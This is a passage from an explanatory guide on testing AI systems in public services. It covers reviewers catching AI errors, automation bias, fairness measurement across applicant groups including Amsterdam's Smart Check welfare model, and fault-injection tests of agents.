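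Overturned right proposals account for a fifth of the wrong decisions in the middle column, even though the overturn rate is low. This rate matters more as the system improves. If 99% of proposals were right and the caseworkers' rates stayed the same, the caseworkers would correct 60 errors a month and introduce 99, lowering accuracy from 99% to 98.6%. A test of reviewers therefore has to include right proposals as well as wrong ones.

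### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on the two kinds of error this causes. People follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A caseworker makes the first kind of error by approving 330 euros although the screen links to the newer lease, and the second by never looking at the bank account because the system didn't flag it.

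Wrong advice from an AI system can mislead experts even when the system helps them on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

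In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched to the AI system's side of a 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI system was right, so the escape rate for wrong advice alone would be higher.

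The effect also depends on who reviews. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Most of the nine used paid online workers or tasks outside the participants' jobs. The evidence was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work. The benefit office should therefore test its own caseworkers instead of using an escape rate from a published experiment.

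### People who check and still miss the error

People who check an agent's work can still approve errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each oversaw a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent error, which the tests did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

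The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, so the escape rate was 61%. In one task, the code that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the required tests. In 40, they examined a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those 35 they didn't recognise what it meant. Logging how often caseworkers open documents would therefore be a poor substitute for counting the errors they stop.

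Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't work well either. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code, so the benefit office can't assume that slower review would catch twice as many errors.

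People caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. If it does, caseworkers at a benefit office may often miss silent errors, because they see long runs of correct renewals.

The catch rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A single average for the benefit office could likewise combine a high catch rate for wrong arithmetic with a very low one for outdated leases. The office should report the rate for each kind of error so that developers can focus on the errors caseworkers rarely catch.

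### What the reviewer believes about the error rate

Reviewers have to decide how thoroughly to check a proposal, and they may decide badly if someone has told them the wrong error rate. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages*, using AI models instead of people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief.

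Under the instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes of lost time and an error that reached the client counted as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worth spending if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 ÷ 600).

The real rate was 30%. When the reviewer, a model, knew this, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In 29 of those 40 reviews, it looked up nothing. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. With the warning, 17.5% of briefs still went out with a wrong figure, and in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer described the rate as unverified but looked up nothing.

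The reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, so it could recognise errors. It also followed its instructions sensibly, since checking isn't worthwhile if the error rate really is 3%. The experiment is good evidence that an AI reviewer can fail because of a wrong number in its instructions, but it isn't direct evidence about people, who may not calculate whether checking is worthwhile.

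If the benefit office tested only renewals and new claims, it would mislead its caseworkers by telling them that 5.3% of proposals are wrong, because the rate for conflicting records and appeals is 44%. The office should instead display the measured error rate for each kind of case, such as 4% for renewals and 60% for appeals. The *International AI Safety Report* lists accurate expectations among the possible remedies for automation bias, but the office would have to test whether displaying the rates changes how many errors its caseworkers catch.

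### Designing a reviewer test

The test should use the caseworkers who will do the job, with their usual screen, queue and time limits. Reviewers under normal conditions take shortcuts they might avoid in a laboratory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Some judged the agent's work by the quality of its plan, or took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They also checked prototypes less thoroughly than code that other systems depended on. The test should run for weeks, because a caseworker may be much more careful with the first 20 approvals than with the next 500. Caseworkers should know that the office sometimes plants errors, but not when or where.

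Next, the testers decide how many errors to plant. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, two thirds of the tasks contained an error, compared with 9.2% of the office's proposals. People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare, as Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). A test with many errors would therefore probably make caseworkers look better at catching them than they are. Lijo notes that the AI experiment could not examine this effect.

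It is safer for the office to test reviewers with a separate set of past applications, for which two experienced people have established the right outcome, than to add errors to its live queue. The live queue already contains the system's own mistakes, so adding errors at the realistic rate would double the total. The testers then mix right and wrong proposals in the real proportions, with more errors among appeals than renewals. If caseworkers review these in their normal queue, the software must block any resulting payment or letter.

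A realistic error rate makes the test long, because the set needs about 1,090 proposals to include 100 wrong ones. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take caseworkers 109 hours. A measured catch rate of 60% would then have a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 30% but not from 55%.

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than natural ones. Someone who changes a single number in a correct proposal often creates a contradiction. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of errors in which one company's figure replaced another's, which left the same number in the brief twice. It caught 44–67% of the other kinds. Natural errors can be more consistent, because one mistake may shape the whole proposal. In the proposal of 330 euros, for example, everything follows from the old lease.

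The benefit office should therefore plant mistakes that its own system made in earlier tests, along with the reasons and citations the system gave. These won't include mistakes that nobody has noticed. The random recheck of one in 50 approved proposals, described earlier, can uncover some of those, and the testers can add them to the next round.

Finally, the test needs a comparison with people working without AI. The office could randomly assign each application either to caseworkers who review the AI's proposals or to caseworkers who decide from the file alone. An auditor would then check the final decisions without knowing which group made them. Lijo recommends a blind audit of both groups, because auditing only the AI-assisted work can't show whether the same errors occur without AI.

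People working with a language model can do better or worse than people working alone. The physicians described above did better with one. Lijo also discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 were faster but right only 70.6% of the time, or 60.0% if they had also received an introduction to prompting. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. If the benefit office compared the two groups only on renewals, it would learn little about what happens on appeals.

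### Displays that help people find errors

Several plausible designs for the reviewer's screen have had disappointing results, though a better screen might still raise the catch rate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

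In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants' comments also suggest why the flowchart did badly, since people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

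The third study combined the checklist with links to the evidence and compared this new display with the original, this time with balanced tasks. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the original, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, an escape rate of 46%. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers.

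Participants found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks next to completed requirements contributed to the higher confidence. Every requirement that the agent reported as complete got a check mark, even when the report was wrong.

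Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had more success with a graph of an agent's steps and the data passed between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged completed office tasks, such as screening CVs and sorting customer reviews. They reached the right verdict in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

The graph helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. In one task, the agent sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations. One of six people noticed the error without the graph, and five of six noticed it with the graph. The graph helped less when the agent had misread a fact, as in the CV task, where the agent treated a fictional place as part of Europe and the number who noticed rose only from two to three out of six. A similar graph might show the benefit office that the letter step never received the language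 note, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the system had used an old lease.

People who looked only at the agent's output reached the right verdict in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who also compared different sources, such as the request and the output, did so in 17 of 23. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to reach the right verdict, so requiring everyone to compare sources might help less than this difference suggests. A more basic limitation is that every run contained an error, so a person who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether the graph made people more accurate or only more suspicious.

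Citations can also mislead reviewers. In the physician study, a supporting citation made physicians more likely to adopt correct advice when they had been wrong (from 34% to 77%), but much less likely to resist wrong advice when they had been right (from 92% to 35%). *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another trial, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

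*Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Asking people to decide before they see the AI system's answer also reduces it. This suggests that the benefit office could show both leases side by side with their dates. On files with conflicting records, it could have the caseworker enter the rent before seeing the proposed amount. The office should test each change with the same mix of right and wrong proposals, and adopt it only if caseworkers catch more errors without overturning many more right proposals.

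Feedback may help too. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results after three tasks, and their catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

### Spending review time where the errors are

An office can also catch more errors by reviewing some cases more thoroughly than others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and compared two ways of directing reviewers before payment. A statistical risk score picks out cases likely to contain an error but doesn't show where the error is. An AI flag identifies a specific problem, such as wages that don't match a payslip.

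Under the main assumptions, review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that also used AI flags. Much of the flags' advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions about reviewers. It assumes that a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one part of a file and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there, but needs five minutes to check a flag and has an 80% chance of correcting a real error. Using the flags was still cheaper when Chohlas-Wood varied these numbers widely, but nobody has measured how often reviewers correct errors in a working office. AI flags also can't reveal a job the applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no trace of it.

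The invented office promised applicants that a person would look at every decision, so it can't skip cases, but it can spend more time on some than others. At six minutes for each of 10,000 proposals, review takes 1,000 hours a month. The office could spend three minutes on each renewal and new claim, leaving 33 minutes for each appeal and each file with conflicting records. Suppose the catch rate then fell from 60% to 40% for the first group, which contains 480 errors, and rose to 90% for the second, which contains 440. Caseworkers would catch 588 errors (192 + 396), compared with 552 before.

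This plan would catch only 36 more errors in the same number of hours, and the gain would disappear if the catch rate on renewals and new claims fell to 30%. The office needs to measure how the catch rate changes with review time before it redistributes the work. It should also consider that the plan would help people with appeals but hurt people with ordinary claims.

### Counting review as a cost

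Any calculation of the time an AI system saves should include the time people spend reviewing its work. In GDPval, the benchmark of professional work, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. Lijo points out that if experts review every result, even an instant and perfect AI system could make this work at most 3.7 times as fast. Corrections add more time. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they have to review the code again after an agent fixes a problem, because the agent may have changed something else.

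Review times for benefits are shorter. Chohlas-Wood cites a US state where experienced staff took under five minutes to check a case for income errors alone, and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. A short review can look efficient because it finds few errors, so the office should always report review time with the escape rate.

Lijo combines time and errors in a break-even cost:

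break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per case ÷ extra errors per case

Suppose caseworkers in the invented office took 30 minutes to decide an application without AI and got 3% wrong. With AI, they spend six minutes, including corrections, and 4.6% of final decisions are wrong. The system saves 24 minutes per application but adds 1.6 errors per 100 applications, so it saves time overall only if correcting an additional wrong decision takes less than 24 ÷ 0.016 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. If caseworkers caught only 30% of wrong proposals, that limit would fall to about nine hours.

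Those hours should count the time of everyone who deals with the mistake, including the applicant, the landlord and the tribunal. The calculation still leaves out harm that nobody can measure in working hours, such as a family losing its home while it waits for a correction. The office can use the calculation to reject a system that doesn't save time, but a system that does save time may still make too many mistakes to be acceptable.

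## Testing what happens to different groups of affected people

In the invented benefit office, 4.6% of final decisions are still wrong after review. These mistakes probably don't affect all applicants equally. Someone with two leases who can't read the office's letters is at greater risk than someone renewing with one lease and one job, so testers need to measure results for different groups as well as for the whole office.

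### Choosing the groups

Many affected people never use the system. A hospital's scheduling system affects patients and the relatives who take time off to care for them, and a housing company's system for ranking repairs affects its tenants. In the benefit office, the people affected include the employees who correct the system's mistakes and the applicant's family and landlord. A system that saves caseworkers an hour may add two hours of work for the staff who answer the phones.

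Testers can choose groups by asking how harm could arise at each step and who would be exposed to it. The table gives examples for the invented office.

| How harm could arise | Who is exposed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Letters are in the official language | Applicants who need an interpreter | Ask speakers of other languages to explain what a letter requires |
| The online form doesn't work with a screen reader | Blind applicants | Have blind people complete an application |
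| Records don't fit the usual pattern | People with several jobs, or a name that two offices spell differently | Run files with these features through the whole system |
| The connection drops during an upload | People who apply on an old phone | Interrupt the upload and check for lost or duplicate documents |
| Someone has to correct mistakes | Phone staff and caseworkers | Count the hours they spend on corrections |

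This method finds only harms that someone can imagine, so the office should also compare groups that discrimination law protects, even if nobody has a theory about why their results would differ. It may also need to divide broad groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evaluation across 83 languages in which AI models did substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. An average for everyone who needs an interpreter could therefore hide a problem with one language.

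Combinations of characteristics matter because one difficulty can make another worse. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States completed online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, with the help of an AI agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was 8 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34 and 19 among those aged 55 and over. A comparison by age alone could have missed this, because success rose slightly with age among Standard American English speakers and fell among the others. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the exact numbers may not hold today.

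The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with real people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user, for example because of a misunderstanding. A benefit office shouldn't exclude such failures from its results, since the applicant goes without the money regardless of what caused the failure.

The office can't test every combination of characteristics, because even ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 45 pairs and 1,024 full combinations. It should test the few where it has a reason to expect trouble. For example, applicants who need an interpreter and also have conflicting records would have to explain the conflict in a language they barely speak.

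### How many cases a group needs

Suppose the invented office tests 500 applications drawn at random, and 20 of them (4%) come from applicants who need an interpreter. The final decision is wrong in two of those 20 cases and in 21 of the other 480. Overall, 23 of 500 decisions are wrong, or 4.6%, but the rate for applicants who need an interpreter is 10%. The group is so small that it has little effect on the overall rate. Even if all 20 of their decisions had been wrong, 91.8% of the office's decisions would still have been right.

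The 10% failure rate is also very uncertain. With two failures in 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30%. The system might fail these applicants slightly less often than everyone else, or it might fail almost a third of them.

To compare two groups reliably, testers need far more cases. If the true failure rates are 5% and 10%, they need about 435 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A random sample would have to contain about 10,900 applications to include 435 from applicants who need an interpreter. Oversampling those applicants reduces the total to 870, but testers then need to weight the results when calculating the overall average.

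Oversampling can't help when there are too few people to sample. If five deaf applicants a month need a sign-language interpreter, the office would take more than seven years to collect 435 cases. Five successes in five cases would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Running the same five files 100 times would show how consistently the system handles those files without adding any applicants to the sample.

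For very small groups, the office can examine every case by hand and investigate if even one fails seriously. It can also run paired tests. For example, testers can copy 200 ordinary files, add a note that the applicant needs a sign-language interpreter, and run both versions. Because everything else is the same, a paired test usually needs fewer cases than a comparison of different people. However, the copied files lack whatever else is unusual about real files from applicants who need interpreters.

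Comparing many groups creates false alarms. If testers compare 20 pairs of groups that don't really differ, they should expect about one difference to look significant by chance at the 5% level. They can correct for the number of comparisons, or check a suspicious result on new cases.

### Following a group through the task

Testers should measure each group at every step to find out where a difference between groups arises. The table shows the invented office's monthly figures separately for applicants who need an interpreter and for everyone else.

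| Each month in the invented office | Need an interpreter | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 400 | 9,600 |
| Wrong proposals | 60 (15%) | 860 (9.0%) |
| Wrong proposals that escape review | 30 (50% of wrong ones) | 338 (39%) |
| Right proposals that reviewers overturn | 10 (2.9% of right ones) | 81 (0.9%) |
| Wrong final decisions | 40 (10%) | 419 (4.4%) |
| Wrong decisions that applicants appeal | 4 (10% of wrong ones) | 126 (30%) |
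| Wrong decisions left if every appeal succeeds | 36 (9.0%) | 293 (3.1%) |

The AI system's proposals are wrong 1.7 times as often for applicants who need an interpreter as for other applicants. That ratio rises to 2.3 after caseworkers review the proposals, and to almost three after appeals. Caseworkers may trust a proposal because they can't read the applicant's documents, and applicants may not appeal because the letter explaining their right to do so is in the official language. A better model would therefore remove only part of the gap. The office would also need to give caseworkers translated documents and send applicants translated letters.

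Like the office's log, the table leaves out people who never applied. Suppose a city survey found that 7% of tenants who qualify for the benefit need an interpreter, but these tenants submit only 4% of applications. To find out whether some of them give up on the form, the office could ask advice centres and watch people try to complete it.

### What current AI systems do with different wording

Several recent studies have tested whether language-model systems work differently for different groups of people. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles and varieties of English, keeping the facts and the correct outcome the same. In one set of conversations, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra had to use tools such as a calendar or an email search. It succeeded 52.7% of the time with the original wording. Its success rate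 fell by 22.4 percentage points when the user hinted at the request, by 14.7 points when the request was in Indian English, and by 13.9 points when it was very formal.

With hints and formal wording, the agent mostly erred by leaving out required actions and did not take noticeably more wrong ones. On a second set of tasks, it used no tool in 12.2% of tasks with formal wording, up from 0.4%. In the benefit office, an applicant who politely writes "I was wondering whether my new rent makes a difference" might get a friendly reply but no recalculation.

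A program produced the language varieties by applying as many documented features as possible, so those results are a deliberate worst case, not a picture of how people in India or Singapore normally write. But the study gives little reason to expect better models alone to solve the problem, because GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest of three models on the original requests and also had the most statistically significant changes when the wording changed.

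The best model on average may not be the best for a particular group. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested nine models on computer tasks. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original requests to 0.402 with requests from simulated older users, and Gemini dropped from near the top to seventh place. But simulated users are a weak substitute for real ones. Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with simulated and real users differed by an average of 12 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20 for African American Vernacular English speakers. The office should use simulations to find possible problems, then test with real applicants.

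There is also good evidence against one kind of bias, racial bias based on an applicant's name. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. In the main comparisons, applications differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested a race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted differences of known size in the data to check that their method could detect bias. The method recovered large differences well, but it did not reliably recover differences as small as those reported in earlier studies.

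This is consistent with the email study, because changing a name leaves the content of an application unchanged, while an unfamiliar way of writing can make the request harder for a system to interpret. Models also recognise simple name-swap tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models the purpose of a request with four applications that were identical except for the names, 89% of the answers described it as a fairness or bias test. The benefit office could easily run a name-swap test, but passing it would reveal little about how the system treats applicants who write in another dialect or send unusual documents.

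Tests of wording need a control, because any rewriting can change a model's answer. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) varied the style of complaints that described the same facts. The writer's apparent identity accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in one system's output for the same complaint. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, the particular paraphrase, the order of the answer options and random noise. Before the benefit office attributes a different result to dialect, it should rewrite the same application several times in the original style to see how much the result varies without a change of dialect.

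### False positives and false negatives

Some systems flag people for an investigation, and these can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on someone whose application is in order. A false negative is a missed application that did need investigating. Testers calculate both rates separately for each group:

false positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone whose application is in order

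false negative rate = people wrongly missed ÷ everyone whose application needs investigating

Equalising one error rate across groups can leave the other unequal. Suppose the invented office adds a program that gives each application a risk score, and sets each group's threshold so that the program wrongly flags 10% of the applications that are in order. The program then catches 80% of the faulty applications from most applicants but only 50% of those from applicants who need an interpreter, because it reads their documents badly. The false positive rates are equal, but the false negative rates are 20% and 50%. The office could lower the threshold for the second group until the program catches 80% there too, but it might then wrongly flag 30% of that group's applications that are in order.

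Even if both rates are the same for two groups, flags can be wrong more often in one group than in the other. Suppose the program catches 80% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants. If 200 applications in the first group are faulty, the program flags 160 of them and 80 correct ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. If 100 are faulty in the second group, it flags 80 of them and 90 correct ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. When groups differ in how often applications are faulty, an imperfect system can't equalise both rates and the share of flags that are wrong, so someone has to decide which of the three measures matters most.

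### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make this decision for Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts its history from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city began designing the model in 2019, the year it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

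Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first step, flag fewer people and find more real errors. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether a flagged application was worth investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

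Smart Check was a statistical model, much simpler than a language model. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, and flagged scores above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudice in the caseworkers' choices.

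Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality. The false negative rates in the table can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Measure for the original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
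| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures imply that about half of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigating. Those shares are far higher than among ordinary applicants, so the figures are better for comparing measures than for predicting how many people the model would flag. A critic could point out that non-Dutch people whose applications were in order were 70% more likely to be flagged, though a defender could answer that flags on non-Dutch people were more often justified. The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The gap by that measure was 29%.

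The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. Their errors instead affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

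To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had missed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

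In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The journalists report that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. According to its final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The published summaries don't explain why the two accounts differ on performance.

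The city had good reason to call the bias analysis inconclusive, since the pilot was small. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, for example, testers would need about 3,200 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that 22% relative difference. The pilot had only 1,600 applicants in total, so some of the reversal could be chance. For the same reason, a small pilot that showed no difference wouldn't have proved that the model was fair.

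In November 2023, the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Stopping the pilot prevented further harm from the model, but Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that it returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. His criticism is fair, though it supports correcting the caseworkers' process more than using the model. When the benefit office compares its AI system with caseworkers working alone, it should break down both sets of errors by group.

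### When the right answer is the wrong target

All these comparisons assume that testers know which decisions were right. In Smart Check's training data, the right answers were staff judgements about which applications were worth investigating, and the city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective.

A well-known example of a bad target comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that selected patients with complex illnesses for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted.

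The researchers compared the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with the patients' medical records. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Selecting patients by their actual health would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Comparing only predicted and actual costs would have revealed little wrong, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, changing what the program predicted reduced the bias by 84%.

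The benefit office could make the same mistake by assuming that every decision without an appeal is correct. In the invented figures, 90% of wrong decisions about applicants who need an interpreter would be counted as correct, compared with 70% for everyone else. The error rate would appear to be 1% for applicants who need an interpreter and 1.3% for everyone else, although the true rates are 10% and 4.4%. The office's random rechecks should therefore cover enough cases from each group, with an interpreter where necessary.

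### Consulting the people affected

Affected people can point out harms that testers would miss, and they may object to the whole project. Amsterdam presented Smart Check in late 2021 to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council objected to variables such as year of birth, and the developers removed age and some others. But the council's main advice, in March 2022, was to stop the project, because it considered using so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

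The city continued for another year and a half, then stopped, partly for reasons the council had raised. The city wrote that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in development. This is true of the choice of variables, but the council had no power over the decision that mattered most to it. The city later abolished the council's legal basis after an evaluation found that the participation system wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

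The benefit office should consult applicants before it chooses a system, while they can still influence whether to automate the work at all. It should pay them for their time, provide interpreters, and publish their advice and its response. Applicants can also help with the tests by choosing which failures count as serious. A two-week delay might seem minor to caseworkers but serious to a tenant who is behind on rent. The office should also speak to people who never applied. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't claimed it.

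### Collecting sensitive data

To compare groups, an office has to know who belongs to each one, and people have good reasons not to disclose this. An applicant may fear that a caseworker will see a note about a disability, or that another department will use a record of nationality against them. If the most worried people refuse to answer, the results will leave out some of those at greatest risk.

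But leaving out sensitive data doesn't make a system fair. Smart Check didn't use nationality and still produced different results by nationality. The city could detect this only because it had nationality data for its tests, and it missed the effect on parents because it hadn't looked at parenthood. The case for collecting data on a characteristic is strongest when the office has a specific reason to expect harm and will act on the result.

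The office can limit the risks by starting with information it already needs to serve people, such as whether someone needs an interpreter. For other characteristics, it can ask volunteers, explain the purpose, and store their answers where caseworkers and the AI system can't see them.

Outsiders can also check results without seeing anyone's file. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists individual records, so the journalists designed the tests and the city ran them, sharing only the totals for each group. This method requires trusting the city, which could have altered the numbers. The journalists saw no sign of that, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own results. Totals can also identify people in very small groups. If the benefit office published that one of its five deaf applicants had lost an appeal, a neighbour might know who it was, so an independent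 auditor should review such cases in confidence.

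## Testing under attack and when other systems fail

The tests so far have mostly used genuine documents and working outside services. In the invented benefit office, an applicant may also send a forged payslip, or the bank's payment service may stop responding halfway through a transfer. Testers can examine attacks and outages by changing one condition at a time, as described earlier, and comparing each altered run with a normal one.

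### Changing one condition at a time

For the single parent's application, the normal run should end with an award of 450 euros. The testers then restore the databases and run the application again with a fault, such as the wage register being offline. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 650 business procedures in 3,220 versions, which keep the task the same but vary the inputs and errors. Each run is checked for missing, duplicated and unintended changes.

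*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that automates the comparison. The software records every response from the agent's tools during a normal run. In the second run, it replays those responses but changes one of them, for example into an error message or an outdated figure. If the agent then takes a new path, its new calls go to the real tools. Developers can add a third run to test a repair against the same fault. For the weakest of five agents, automatically retrying failed calls raised the success rate on timeouts from 30% to 100%. Retrying did little for outdated data, because a retry returns the same old figure.

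One normal run is not enough for this comparison, because agents vary from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), two normal runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a normal run. A tester with only one normal run might conclude that the timeout changed the result in about 40% of cases, but almost all of those differences would have appeared without the timeout. Of the four faults tested, only removing a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

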